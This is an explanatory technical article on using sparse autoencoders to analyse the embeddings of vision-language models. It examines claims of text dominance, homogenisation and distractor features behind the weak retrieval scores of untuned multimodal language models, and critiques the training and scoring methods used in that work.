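# Using sparse autoencoders to find text dominance and distractor features in vision-language models

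## Vision-language models, their embeddings and sparse autoencoders

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. Some write text about a picture, while others measure how well a picture and a sentence match. Both kinds turn their input into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that mean little to a person individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that rewrites such a vector as a weighted sum of a few components, called features, from a large learned set. In good cases, a feature responds to something a person can name, such as snow, a kitchen or a question about colour.

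Models that describe photographs fluently do badly when someone uses their internal vectors to search for photographs. To find out why, Feng, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings*, trained SAEs on four such models and attributed much of the problem to an excess of text features. Most of their measures come from *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* by Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), who had trained SAEs on CLIP, which matches images with captions, and on three other models.

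### Two ways of training on images and text

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and generates text. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's PaliGemma 2 are examples. *LamRA* (2024), a paper on adapting such models to search, lists the usual parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches and computes a vector for each patch (some models then merge neighbouring patches). The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The language model receives the image vectors, called image tokens, and the text vectors as one sequence. A photograph followed by "What is the dog doing?" may become a few hundred image tokens and then about six text tokens. Chameleon,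 a model from Meta, instead replaces the image with codes from a fixed vocabulary and treats them like words.

The language model then updates every token's vector at each layer with information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses a hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, and never compares one input with another.

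A contrastive model rests on exactly that comparison. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and each encoder outputs a single vector of the same length. Its developers trained it on batches of images with their captions, so that matching pairs moved together and all other pairings moved apart. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Retriever*, write the standard loss for one query as

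$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(q,d^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{d}\exp\big(s(q,d)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $q$ is the query, such as a caption, and $d^{+}$ is the matching image. The sum runs over $d^{+}$ and the non-matching images, $s$ is the similarity of two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much weight the loss gives to the non-matching images most similar to the query. The loss falls when the matching image becomes more similar to the caption relative to the non-matching ones. Google's SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2 use a variant that serves the same purpose but computes the loss for each pair separately.

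### From hidden states to search results

Search needs one vector for a whole input, an embedding. CLIP outputs one directly. A multimodal language model gives a hidden state for each of its $n$ tokens, and somebody has to decide how to reduce them to one. Feng and colleagues take the mean of the last-layer hidden states, a step called mean pooling:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$$

A common alternative is to append an instruction such as "Summarize the above image in one word" and keep only the hidden state of the last token.

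A search system compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose embeddings have two entries instead of thousands. The query "a dog on a surfboard" has the embedding (3, 4), and three photographs have (4, 3), (0, 5) and (5, 0). Their cosine similarities to the query are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, and the system returns them in that order. If the photograph at (0, 5) is the one that shows the surfing dog, the system ranks the correct result second.

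Recall@k is the share of queries for which a correct candidate appears among the first k results. If the correct candidates for four queries appear at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 30, Recall@1 is 25% and Recall@5 is 75%. Retrieval is fast because a candidate's embedding does not depend on the query, which lets the operator compute millions of embeddings in advance.

Even after contrastive training, image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe these regions as separate cones, and researchers call the separation the modality gap. The gap does little harm when the candidates are all images or all texts, because it then separates the query from every candidate. In *UniIR*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed the harm it can do in a mixed pool. They used everyday photo captions to search 5.6 million images and texts. CLIP, without further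 training, returned other texts, and its recall for the photographs was zero.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

A last-layer hidden state of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has 4,096 entries. If each entry stood for one concept, the model could represent only 4,096 concepts, which seems too few for everything that photographs and sentences contain. It could represent more if each feature had its own direction in this space instead. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but vastly more can be nearly so. Features whose directions are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other, so measuring one feature's strength also picks up a little of the others that are active. This interference stays small if only a handful of features are active on any one input. A network could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, provided that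 each is rare.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trace the idea to computational neuroscience in the 1990s, which modelled sensory input as sparse sums of patterns from an "overcomplete" set, one with more patterns than dimensions. The idea remains a hypothesis for any given language model. Researchers who train an SAE assume it is true and use the SAE to search for the directions.

The SAE has two parts. An encoder takes a vector $h$ with $d$ entries and computes $c$ activations, one per feature, where $c$ is much larger than $d$. A decoder adds up the features' directions, weighted by these activations:

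$$z = \Phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i\, d_i$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\Phi$ is a function that sets most or all of the low values to zero. The activation $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and the vector $d_i$ is that feature's direction. Together, the directions form the dictionary. For each multimodal language model, Feng and colleagues use a dictionary of 32,768 features, eight for every dimension of Qwen3-VL-8B.

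Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ resemble the original $h$ while few features are active. The loss in its classic form has a term for each aim:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the activations, weighted by $\alpha$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that this penalty has the side effect of shrinking the activations that remain, so the SAE understates how strongly features are present.

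The Top-K rule avoids the penalty by keeping the K largest activations for each vector and setting all others to zero. With K = 2 and raw values of 2.1, −0.3, 0.4, 1.7 and 0.9, the SAE keeps 2.1 and 1.7, and the reconstruction is $2.1\,d_1 + 1.7\,d_4$. Feng and colleagues give the penalised loss as the general formula but use Top-K in their experiments. Papadimitriou and colleagues mostly use a variant, BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs, so a crowded street scene can use more features than a plain wall.

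Neither version guarantees that the features it finds are the ones the model uses. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and several dictionaries may achieve that. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial vectors generated from 128 known features. A Top-K SAE recovered 98.4% of these features with K at 20 and 23.4% with K at 50. For a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

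### Poor search scores on M-BEIR

Feng and colleagues set out to explain a weakness that shows up on M-BEIR, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues assembled from ten existing datasets. It covers eight kinds of search, which differ in whether the query and the candidates are texts, images or both. The tasks include finding the photograph that fits a caption and finding the Wikipedia paragraph that answers a written question. In a fashion task, the query is a picture of a garment plus a note on how the result should differ. The datasets and tasks combine into 16 tests with about 190,000 queries. The score is Recall@10 on the two fashion datasets and Recall@5 on the rest.

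Feng and colleagues ran four multimodal language models on M-BEIR without training them for retrieval. The table gives each model's average over all 16 tests and its results on three of those tests, in per cent.

| Model | Average | Photo to caption (COCO) | Photo to near-identical photo (NIGHTS) | Photo and question to photo and text (OVEN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.82 | 15.44 | 25.80 | 0.16 |
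| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.28 | 13.86 | 25.14 | 0.14 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 7.60 | 14.22 | 24.67 | 0.93 |
| Chameleon-7B | 4.67 | 9.18 | 19.16 | 0.25 |
| CLIP | 32.5 | 79.0 | 26.1 | 38.8 |
| SigLIP | 37.2 | 88.2 | 28.9 | 41.7 |

The contrastive models are far smaller and score roughly four to eight times as high on average, but the gap is uneven. On NIGHTS, where the query and candidates are all images, three of the four multimodal language models score within two points of CLIP. This is weak evidence that their embeddings retain visual information, because the test hardly separates good retrievers from bad ones, and even the fine-tuned model in *LamRA* scores only 32.1. A shortage of visual information cannot explain the gap on text-only retrieval, where Qwen2-VL-7B scores 18.98 and CLIP 36.2 at finding a Wikipedia paragraph for a written question.

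The M-BEIR scores that Feng and colleagues report for CLIP and SigLIP are identical, on every test, to those Wei and colleagues had published for the large versions of these models when searching each dataset's own pool. But Feng and colleagues used their SAEs to analyze a smaller CLIP and the base version of SigLIP 2, so their feature statistics and their M-BEIR scores for contrastive models come from different networks.

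The method of reading out the embedding also matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues chose mean pooling because it beat the alternatives in their tests. On photo-to-caption search with Qwen2-VL-7B, it scored 15.44, against 2.65 for the last token. Yet *LamRA*, which uses the last hidden state after a "one word" prompt, reports 46.6 for the untuned Qwen2-VL-7B on the same task and 23.0 on average. The two results are hard to reconcile, since Feng and colleagues describe almost the same prompt. If 23.0 is the fairer figure, the gap to CLIP shrinks from 26 points to under ten.

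*FreeRet* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found further gains in the same place. In Qwen2.5-VL, the vector changes direction only slightly from step to step (cosine similarities above 0.9 across most of the last layers) until the final feed-forward block. There the similarity drops below 0.3, and the vector turns towards the one that represents the predicted next word. Taking the embedding from just before this block raised the share of cases in which the 7-billion-parameter model ranked the right answer first from 47.97% to 53.68% on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 datasets. More specific prompts brought a gain of about eight points. Neither change required training. Part of the embeddings' weakness may therefore come from the final block, and Feng and colleagues read their embeddings after it.

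### What fine-tuning changes

Multimodal language models can be good retrievers once they are trained for retrieval. *LamRA* fine-tunes Qwen2-VL-7B with a contrastive loss and raises its M-BEIR average from 23.0 to 56.6, well above the untuned CLIP and SigLIP. Zhao and colleagues report a best average of 61.0, from a model built on a retrieval version of Qwen3-VL. *V-Retrver* (2026), which also reasons about the candidates it finds, reaches 69.7. On MMEB, CLIP-type models now lag well behind tuned multimodal language models, according to *Magic-MM-Embedding* (2026). The enlarged version, MMEB-v2, has 78 datasets and includes video and scanned documents. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) took first place on the MMEB-v2 leaderboard in August 2026 with 80.6.

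The puzzle therefore concerns only untuned models, and the architecture is not the obstacle. The first training stage in *LamRA* uses pairs of sentences and no images, and the vision encoder stays frozen throughout, yet this stage alone raises the M-BEIR average from 23.0 to 36.2. Text-only training is very unlikely to have improved the model's vision, so much of what multimodal search needs was probably already present, in a form that cosine similarity could not use.

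The simplest explanation for the gap is that nobody had trained these models to make embeddings comparable. Feng and colleagues accept this as a partial explanation but consider the gap too large for it to be the only one. They look for specific faults in the representations and make three claims.

The first is text dominance. Most of the features an SAE finds in a multimodal language model respond to text, according to a modality score that compares each feature's average activation on text and on images. Feng and colleagues infer that text-related features take up most of the representation and leave too little room for the visual information needed for retrieval.

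The most active features in these models are largely the same ones that link matching images and texts. Feng and colleagues also claim that these links help a model write about what an image shows but make different inputs hard to tell apart through homogenisation, in which the embeddings of different inputs drift towards one another.

Feng and colleagues claim that the features with the greatest weight in similarity scores are distractors, which make the ranking worse by raising the scores of both right and wrong candidates. In their experiments, retrieval improved when they removed the directions of these features from the embeddings. It also improved when they applied whitening, a linear transformation that centres the embeddings and equalises their variance in all directions.

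## Training the autoencoder on a multimodal model's hidden states

To train an SAE, researchers run a model on many inputs, collect its hidden states and fit the dictionary to them. Feng and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. They ran each multimodal language model on a small part of the dataset at a time, stored the last-layer hidden states in a buffer and drew batches of 4,096 vectors from it at random. Without random sampling, hidden states from the same photograph, which resemble each other, would end up in the same batch. For CLIP and SigLIP 2, they trained the SAEs on the final embeddings.

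They report training the SAE for Qwen2-VL on about 28 billion activations but do not define an activation. If it is the hidden state of one token, the SAE went through COCO several hundred times, since the dataset has roughly 100,000 captioned photographs, each of which becomes a few hundred tokens. If it is a single entry of a hidden state, of which Qwen2-VL has 3,584 per token, the SAE received only about 7.8 million hidden states, which is less than one pass through the data and would be a short run for so large a dictionary.

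Two other groups made different choices. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied how LLaVA-NeXT, an open multimodal language model, represents the contents of images. They trained their SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used a method they call MMDiff to look for features that change when developers turn a language model into a multimodal one. The first two rows of the table describe the SAEs of Feng and colleagues, the third those of Rajaram and colleagues, and the fourth those of Batra and colleagues.

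| Models | Layer | Training inputs | Features | Active features per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL, PaliGemma 2, Chameleon | Last | COCO photographs and captions | 32,768 | 50 |
| CLIP, SigLIP 2 | Final embedding | COCO photographs and captions | 7,168 | Not stated |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 | 1.2 million images with captions | About 32,000 | 5 on average |
| LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2, InternVL3.5 | Every layer | 50,000 images with questions | About 16,000 or 32,000 | About 50 |

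### The layer

Feng and colleagues chose the last layer because it gave the best results when they tested embeddings from each layer of Qwen2-VL and PaliGemma 2 on photo-to-caption search on COCO. Scores generally rose with depth, although Qwen2-VL also had a spike in its first layers. Zhu and colleagues got better embeddings from Qwen2.5-VL just before the final feed-forward block. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because that point lies inside the last layer and Feng and colleagues compared only the outputs of whole layers.

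Training the SAE on last-layer hidden states makes sense for explaining search scores, because the SAE then describes the vectors that the search uses. These are also the hidden states that next-word prediction influences most directly. The model multiplies a last-layer hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, and each product is the score of one possible next token. After "a dog on a", the hidden state has to give "surfboard" a higher score than "the". No later layer uses this hidden state, so the model can drop any information that does not help predict the next token. A feature that the SAE finds in this layer may therefore stand for the next word, even if nothing in the input so far corresponds to it.

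Developers usually compute the training loss on text alone, so the hidden state at an image token does not have to predict anything. In the middle layers it still affects the model's predictions, because later text tokens take in information from it. No token takes in information from the last layer's hidden states, so training does not directly constrain what they contain at image tokens. The last layer processes image tokens with the same weights that prepare text tokens for word prediction, and these weights could make image tokens look more like text even if the model has no use for the similarity.

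Rajaram and colleagues found signs that LLaVA-NeXT stops using its image tokens well before the last layer. They set the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time, and GPT-4o-mini rated how coherent the model's description of the picture was. Zeroing them in early layers ruined the description, but after layer 12 of 32 it made almost no difference. A fluent description of the wrong scene would still be rated coherent, so this result is weak evidence alone, but a second experiment agrees with it. Rajaram and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states of two kinds of object and added it to the image tokens, to make the model describe, say, a pizza where the photograph shows a chicken. This worked best in early layers, apparently because the model had moved the information it needed to the text tokens by the later ones. If Qwen3-VL and PaliGemma 2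 work similarly, the last layer's image tokens alone are a poor place to look for the information these models have about an image.

An SAE trained on a middle layer would probably show a different balance between text and images, though not necessarily more shared features. Rajaram and colleagues showed human graders the images and texts that activated randomly chosen features, and asked whether the two had the same meaning. The graders said yes for a larger share of features in deeper layers. A result from one layer therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the whole model.

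Chameleon is a useful contrast because Meta trained it to predict the codes that make up an image as well as words, so its last-layer hidden states at image positions are used to score the possible next image codes. If text dominance arises because models predict only text, Chameleon should show less of it. But a difference would be hard to interpret, because turning an image into codes also loses some detail. Chameleon also has the lowest M-BEIR average of the four models, so learning to predict image codes is evidently not enough to produce good embeddings.

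### Image tokens and text tokens

A photograph contributes many more tokens than its caption. The version of PaliGemma 2 that Feng and colleagues used turns each image into 256 tokens, whereas a COCO caption has about a dozen. An SAE trained on all of them would mostly learn to reconstruct the hidden states of image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues consider it imperative to balance the two types, and they mixed image and text tokens in their batches.

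The paper by Feng and colleagues does not give the ratio of image to text tokens in its training data. This ratio matters when counting text features because it influences which features an SAE finds. Papadimitriou and colleagues got more text-specific features when they trained on more text embeddings, although the most active features stayed the same. A majority of text features would be more striking if Feng and colleagues used every token as it came, since most of their data would then be image tokens, than if they raised the share of text.

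They also do not specify whether the models processed the captions alone or after the photographs, or what the prompt was. The image usually comes first, and in most of these models a token can take in information only from tokens before it. The hidden state of an image token then contains nothing from the caption, while the hidden state of a caption word may contain a great deal about the photograph. An SAE's training data would include text tokens that carry this visual information only if the model processed the captions together with the photographs.

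Batra and colleagues compared the options directly. They used VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images, and trained three SAEs for each layer. All of them received hidden states from the same runs of the same model, with identical settings. The full-sequence SAE had to reconstruct every token, the image-only SAE just the image tokens, and the text-only SAE just the rest. To compare them, Batra and colleagues used the fraction of variance unexplained:

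$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared reconstruction error. The denominator is the error from using the average hidden state as every reconstruction. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than the average.

In LLaVA-MORE, the text-only SAEs had the lowest FVU across the layers, and it quickly fell close to zero even though they were trained on the fewest tokens. The image-only and full-sequence SAEs improved more slowly and levelled off at a higher FVU.

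Text tokens fitted best largely because all three SAEs started from a dictionary that other researchers had trained on the original language model, before it could process images. Text tokens in the multimodal version still resemble the hidden states in that model, so the text-only SAE had little left to learn. Image tokens come from the projector and look quite different, especially in early layers. The experiment therefore does not show that image tokens are inherently harder to describe with a few features. Testing that would require training text-only and image-only SAEs from random weights, but Batra and colleagues trained only one SAE this way, on the full sequence.

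Text-only SAEs suit MMDiff, which compares features one by one before and after multimodal training. They can also show how much visual information reaches the text tokens. They would be bad for measuring how a model divides its representation between images and text, because they never learn to represent image tokens.

An SAE's training data also limits where it works. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the hidden states of image tokens with their SAE's reconstructions, LLaVA-NeXT lost only a little accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks. When they did the same for all tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance and the answers became incoherent. They think this happened because the SAE was trained on captions and simple instructions, not complicated multiple-choice questions. An SAE trained on COCO may likewise reconstruct the encyclopaedia passages and fashion notes in M-BEIR poorly.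 Feng and colleagues' findings with their COCO-trained SAE therefore apply most safely to caption search, which is also where they tested removing distractor features.

### Dictionary width and K

A wider dictionary tends to divide features more finely, so a single feature for dogs may become separate features for different breeds. Dictionary width therefore affects any claim like "most features respond to text", because such claims count dictionary entries. If a caption topic takes up ten entries and a visual texture takes up one, the count is a poor measure of how much of the hidden state each accounts for.

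Feng and colleagues used dictionaries of similar size relative to vector length for the two model families, with about 8 to 14 features per dimension for the multimodal language models and 9 to 14 for the contrastive ones. The absolute sizes differ greatly, so the top 1% of features, which some later comparisons examine, is about 328 features for Qwen3-VL and 72 for CLIP.

The value of K does not appear in the paper's appendix on training. Feng, Sheng and colleagues released the trained weights in *SAE Checkpoints for Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings*, with a usage example that sets K to 50. K is a setting, not a learned weight, so the example is good evidence of the value used in training but does not prove it.

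With K at 50, the SAE describes every token with 50 features, which may be enough for a word but too few for a detailed image patch. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Prisma*, a toolkit for studying vision models, that effective SAEs for these models can be much less sparse than SAEs for language models. If 50 is too few, the SAE would leave out the weaker visual features, and the hidden states would appear to contain less visual information than they do.

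Separate FVU values for image tokens and text tokens would make this easy to check, but the appendix reports no reconstruction error. Simply raising K is not a safe remedy, as the experiment with 128 known features showed. The SAEs for LLaVA-NeXT instead have few active features, only five per token on average. Rajaram and colleagues trained them with the penalised loss, which, unlike Top-K, lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

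### Random weights or a language model's dictionary

Feng and colleagues don't mention starting from an existing dictionary, so their SAEs presumably began with random weights. Batra and colleagues started from published SAEs for the language models inside LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5. As a control, they also trained SAEs for LLaVA-MORE from random weights, and these had the highest reconstruction error.

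However, the control was at a disadvantage because an SAE trained from scratch needs more training than one that starts from a finished dictionary, and the dataset was small. LLaVA-MORE turns each image into 576 tokens, so 50,000 images with short questions provide roughly 30 million tokens, about 2% of what Rajaram and colleagues used. The result shows that starting from a language model's dictionary saves a lot of training, but doesn't show that it describes the hidden states better after enough training.

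Starting from a dictionary trained on text can bias later findings. Such a dictionary already has features for most of the things a caption mentions, and training may adapt one of these to images where an SAE initialized with random weights would have developed a separate image feature. Batra and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature's direction before and after training. The directions hardly changed in the text-only SAEs. In the image-only and full-sequence SAEs, they changed a lot in the early layers and much less in the deeper ones. A dictionary trained on text apparently needs little change to describe image tokens deep in the model. This agrees with the growing share of shared features that Rajaram and colleagues found, and both results suggest that image tokens become more like text as they pass through the layers. Feng and colleagues took their measurements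 at the very end of this process.

Starting the SAE from random weights avoids the bias towards text but makes the features depend more on chance. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features five times, using different random seeds. The average stability was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that the same features return in every run. For the 512 most active features, which account for 99% of all activation, the average was 0.92 when weighted by activity. The most active features that Feng and colleagues list would therefore probably reappear in a second run. A count over all 32,768 features includes many that would not, although the proportion of text features might stay about the same.

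Batra and colleagues report much higher stability. They repeated the training for eight layers of PaliGemma 2 with a different seed, and the directions of corresponding features had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. But much of this agreement was present before training, because both runs began with the same dictionary.

The loss must also be chosen. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, changed it to encourage shared features to be about equally active on images and on texts. With this change, the SAE learned a different solution and reconstructed the embeddings just as well.

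### Trained on single tokens, applied to averages

Feng and colleagues analyse retrieval by feeding each input's mean-pooled embedding into an SAE trained on single tokens. Their feature statistics for the multimodal language models depend on this step.

They defend it on two grounds. Similarity scores come from the pooled vectors, so an explanation of the scores has to break down the pooled vectors. And the encoder is linear up to the point where Top-K comes in, which means that the raw values for the mean are exactly the mean of the raw values for the tokens:

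$$W_{\text{enc}}\,\bar h + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,h_t + b\big)$$

The equation is correct. An earlier version of the paper also claimed that the final activations are equal, which is false in general because Top-K is not linear. The current version limits the claim to the raw values.

Top-K can keep a feature for the pooled vector that it keeps for none of the individual tokens. Suppose an input has two tokens, the SAE has three features, and K is 1. If the raw values are (4, 0, 3) for the first token and (0, 4, 3) for the second, the SAE keeps feature 1 for the first token and feature 2 for the second. The mean of the raw values is (2, 2, 3), so the SAE keeps only feature 3 for the pooled vector.

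Pooling can activate feature 3 even when it is absent from the input. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between the other two, and suppose the encoder computes each feature's raw value as the inner product of the input vector with that feature's direction. The first token is $4d_1$ and the second is $4d_2$. Feature 3 still gets a raw value of about 2.8 for both tokens, through interference from the other two directions. Top-K filters this out for single tokens. But the mean of the two tokens is (2, 2), which points exactly along $d_3$, so the SAE reconstructs it perfectly from feature 3 alone. A low reconstruction error on pooled vectors would therefore not rule out the problem.

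The effect is stronger on real inputs, which have hundreds of tokens. In an input with 300 tokens, a feature with a raw value of 12 at one token and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.04, so it ranks far below a feature with a raw value of 0.5 at every token. Pooling thus favours features that are weakly active everywhere over features that are strongly active in one place. For example, a feature for a small object in a corner of the photograph ranks below a feature that is slightly active at every token because the input is a photograph.

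Part of this dilution is already present in the mean-pooled embedding, which contains very little of the small object, and this makes search less accurate. Top-K adds to the effect. If each of 300 tokens has 50 active features, up to 15,000 features may contribute to the mean, but the SAE can use only 50 to represent it and sets the rest to zero.

This matters for the claims about homogenisation and distractor features. A feature that is weakly present in every input will have a high average activation, be active on both a photograph and its caption, and raise the similarity of almost any two inputs. Feng and colleagues look for features with these properties, and their procedure makes such features more prominent than they are in the tokens.

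They object that reading the tokens separately would miss how features interact during pooling. But the decoder is linear as well. If one computes the activations $z_{t,i}$ for every token $t$, averages them and decodes the result, the outcome is the mean of the token reconstructions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{c}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_{t,i}\Big)\,d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\hat h_t \approx \bar h$$

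Averaged token activations therefore also decompose the pooled vector, and so the similarity score, using only features that fired on actual tokens. In the example, the averaged activations give $2d_1 + 2d_2 = (2, 2)$, the same vector that the SAE reconstructed from feature 3. However, each input then has many more active features, which makes the description harder to read.

Another solution is to train the SAE on pooled vectors. Feng and colleagues did the equivalent for CLIP and SigLIP 2, since those SAEs were both trained on and applied to finished embeddings. When feature statistics differ between these models and Qwen3-VL, the cause may therefore be the models or the procedure. Averaging token activations for Qwen3-VL would help to separate the two causes, and this can be done with the released weights, without training a new SAE.

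## Scoring features as text, image or shared

The claim of text dominance is based on two statistics that Papadimitriou and colleagues had introduced for features of vision-language models. A feature's energy measures how active it is, and its modality score measures how this activity divides between text and images.

### Energy and the modality score

Energy is the average activation of a feature over a dataset:

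$$E_i = \mathbb{E}_z[z_i]$$

Inputs where the feature does not fire count as zeros, so a feature that fires at 2 on one input in ten has an energy of 0.2, the same as a feature that fires at 0.2 on every input.

For the modality score, researchers compute this average separately for texts and for images. If $T_i$ is the average over texts and $I_i$ the average over images, the definition that Feng and colleagues use is

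$$m_i = \frac{T_i}{T_i + I_i}$$

A score of 1 means the feature fires only on text, and 0 means it fires only on images. Papadimitriou and colleagues put $I_i$ in the numerator, which reverses the scale. A feature with a mean activation of 0.6 on text and 0.2 on images scores 0.75 on the first scale and 0.25 on theirs, so readers have to flip one scale to compare the two papers' plots.

Two other groups changed more than the direction. Dhimoïla and colleagues square the activations before averaging them. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, compute a fraction for each matching image-caption pair and average the fractions, which gives every pair the same weight even if the feature fires weakly on it. The table shows how each method scores a feature that fires at 0.6 on every text and at 0.2 on every image.

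| Source | Quantity averaged | Meaning of 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Activation | Image only | 0.25 |
| Feng and colleagues | Activation | Text only | 0.75 |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | Squared activation | Image only | 0.10 |
| Yan and colleagues | Fraction for each pair | Image only | 0.25 |

Squaring the activations makes this feature look more specific to text. It would not change the score of a feature that has an activation of 1 whenever it fires, and fires on 60% of texts and 20% of images. Squaring therefore exaggerates differences in how strongly a feature fires, but not in how often.

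Unequal numbers of texts and images can also distort the results. COCO has five captions for each photograph, so a feature that is equally active on both gets a text share of 0.83 if a researcher sums activations instead of averaging them within each modality. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a paper on another type of SAE, multiplies text energy by 1/5 before computing the score, presumably for this reason. Applying this correction to averages would wrongly lower the same feature's share to 0.17. The modality score as defined above needs no correction, but energy does if it is an average over all inputs, since captions then have five times the weight of photographs. Dhimoïla and colleagues avoid this by computing energy separately for each modality and taking the mean of the two.

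### Features of contrastive models

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions. The embeddings came from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an Apple model that learned by predicting image patches and text. For all four models, the histogram of modality scores has one peak at text only and one at images only, with a smaller group of features around the middle. When features are weighted by energy, nearly all the activation belongs to those that fire on a single modality.

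Weighting makes such a difference because a few features have most of the energy. In the SAE for SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 features hold about 99% of the energy, so on average each has roughly 700 times as much as one of the other 3,584. The most active features tend to represent common things such as "red" or "two women", while the rare ones include yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. A rare feature hardly affects a sum over the whole dataset, but it can still matter in search. The yak feature, for example, may be all that distinguishes a photograph of yaks from one of cows. Feng and colleagues found a similar concentration of energy in every model they studied, including the multimodal language models.

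Whether most of CLIP's features are single-modality or shared also depends on the type of SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from the vector before choosing the next. On the same four models, this gave a much flatter distribution of scores, with many more features that respond to both modalities. Dhimoïla and colleagues combined matching pursuit with their penalty for unequal activity. In their SAEs, most features are shared and moderately active, while a handful of single-modality features have very high energy. In both studies that measured energy, the features with the most energy respond to one modality.

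A standard SAE may also learn separate image and text features for the same concept. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) analyses the geometric reasons for this. Each such pair adds two single-modality features to the count, even though the concept is common to both modalities.

### Features of multimodal language models

Feng and colleagues plot the modality scores for CLIP, SigLIP 2, Qwen3-VL-8B and PaliGemma 2 3B. In all four models, most features are specific to one modality. The distribution is skewed strongly towards text in Qwen3-VL and PaliGemma 2. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, the numbers of text and image features are closer, and more features score in between. The figure omits Qwen2-VL and Chameleon, although they trained SAEs for both and Chameleon would have been the most informative case.

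The figure is a density plot, a smoothed histogram in which the area under a stretch of the curve is the share of features with scores in that range. Feng and colleagues mention no weighting by energy, so a feature that fires on a single caption presumably counts as much as one that fires on every input. They give no percentages, and the smoothing blurs the two ends of the scale, where most features lie. A feature that never fires has no score, because both its averages are zero. Yan and colleagues discard such features, while Feng and colleagues do not mention them.

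Textual features also outnumbered visual ones in an independent count. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT. For each feature, they took the five images and the five texts that activated it most and asked a larger model to describe what each set had in common. They then classified the feature by which description fitted its examples, and called it multimodal if the two descriptions had nearly the same meaning. This gave 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features, with 2,107 left unlabelled. Textual features made up 79% of the labelled features, and 89% in a repeat with COCO data on the first 1,000 features.

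These labels do not depend on activation averages, so they are a useful check on the modality score. But they have their own bias, because it is probably easier to find what five highlighted words have in common than what five partly blacked-out photographs do. An earlier method found 1,391 visual features among the same 5,000, nearly three times as many, though its descriptions fitted the images less well. That is still well below the 2,291 text features, so text features outnumber visual ones even when visual features are labelled much more generously. The size of the multimodal group is much less certain. Lanza and colleagues required a similarity of 0.8 between the two descriptions, and the group would have had 223 members at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9.

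Feng and colleagues looked only at the last layer, which may have added to the lean towards text that they found. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracked the shares of text and audio features through a 24-layer model. Text features made up 12% to 33% of the total in the early and middle layers. In the last layer, the recorded activity leaned heavily towards text tokens, possibly because the final hidden states move back towards the model's text vocabulary. The sequences recorded there were also much shorter, so the layer may not explain all of the difference.

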